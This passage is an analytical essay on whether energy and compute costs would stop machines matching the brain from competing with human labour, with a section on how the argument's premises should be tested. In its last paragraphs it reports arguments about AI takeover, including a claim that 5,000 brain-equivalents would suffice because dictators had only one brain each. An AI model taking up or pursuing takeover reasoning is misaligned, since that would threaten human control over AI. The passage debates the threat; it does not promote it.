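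The new version has a comfortable margin. A thousand times 20 watts is 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour to supply. Doubling the price of electricity and adding 40% for cooling raises this to $5.60, still well below the minimum wage.

The factor of 1,000 is also a premise, and whether it is large enough depends on how much computation the brain's work takes. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, 20 kilowatts supplies 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That covers Carlsmith's mechanistic range, which ends at 10^17, but not the wider range used for the gigawatt site. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a single brain-equivalent would draw 100 megawatts and use $10,000 worth of electricity an hour.

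Electricity is also only a small part of what such a machine costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of building a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, 20 kilowatts of capacity costs $880,000, or about $20 an hour over five years of continuous use. This is ten times the cost of the electricity.

A machine with a thousandfold energy disadvantage would therefore cost more per hour than a worker on the minimum wage, though less than many professionals. Byrnes compared wages only with the cost of electricity, and he expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of power. His argument shows that electricity costs would not prevent machines from competing with people, but not that machine labour would be cheaper overall.

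Cannell largely agreed about electricity costs, but pointed out that the power supply would limit the number of machines. If each machine used 20 kilowatts, the world's entire power output, which he put at under 5 trillion watts, could run only 250 million. So even if one machine could profitably replace a skilled worker, there would not be enough power to replace every worker. He added that energy efficiency matters much more for robots.

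### Objections to the test

The choice of ranges can decide the result. Carlsmith warns that the way he found experts to interview may have favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. AI Impacts lists a published estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for the brain. At that figure, the gigawatt site supplies only a thousandth of a brain-equivalent. Careful authors can misjudge their inputs badly, as Cotra did in 2020 when she expected algorithms to improve far more slowly than they have.

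Giving the value at which the conclusion changes partly remedies this, because readers can then apply their own ranges. The claim that the gigawatt site could run at least one brain-equivalent becomes false if a brain-equivalent needs more than 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's limit based on Landauer's principle, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is just below this.

The argument is also weaker if several premises are wrong at once. The Blackwell Ultra is only a third as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 4-bit numbers, and Fu reported that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' speed. With 8-bit arithmetic and 20% utilisation, the gigawatt site performs about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is less than one brain-equivalent at the top of the range. Neither change alone would take it below one, so a proper test has to vary the premises together as well as separately.

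Varying the premises together is harder when their errors have a common cause. Suppose each of two premises has a 10% chance of being ten times too optimistic. The chance that the result is a hundred times too high is 1% if the errors are independent, but 10% if one mistake causes both. The figures for the brain are vulnerable to this kind of mistake. If neurons do much more than standard models include, a machine may need more FLOP/s, memory and bandwidth than the estimates allow.

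A conclusion can also be too weak to help anyone make a decision. Going by FLOP/s alone, a $44 billion site supplies brain-equivalents at $4.4 billion each at one end of the range and $44 each at the other. The site supplies at least one brain-equivalent in both cases, but a government preparing for mass unemployment would need to know which figure is closer to the truth. The weak conclusion is still useful against someone who dismisses powerful AI because of its energy needs, as Stiefel and Coggan do when they argue that an AI takeover is highly unlikely.

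Authors often add a premise about capability to get from a weak conclusion to a more important one. Cannell estimated that the chips NVIDIA made in 2021 were equivalent to five million brains. When he explained that memory was a tighter constraint, Byrnes took this to mean that the number was about 5,000. Byrnes answered that 5,000 would still be enough for an AI takeover, since Hitler and Stalin had only one brain each. His conclusion still held after a thousandfold cut in the estimate, but it now depended on an analogy with two dictators, who had millions of people working and fighting for them.
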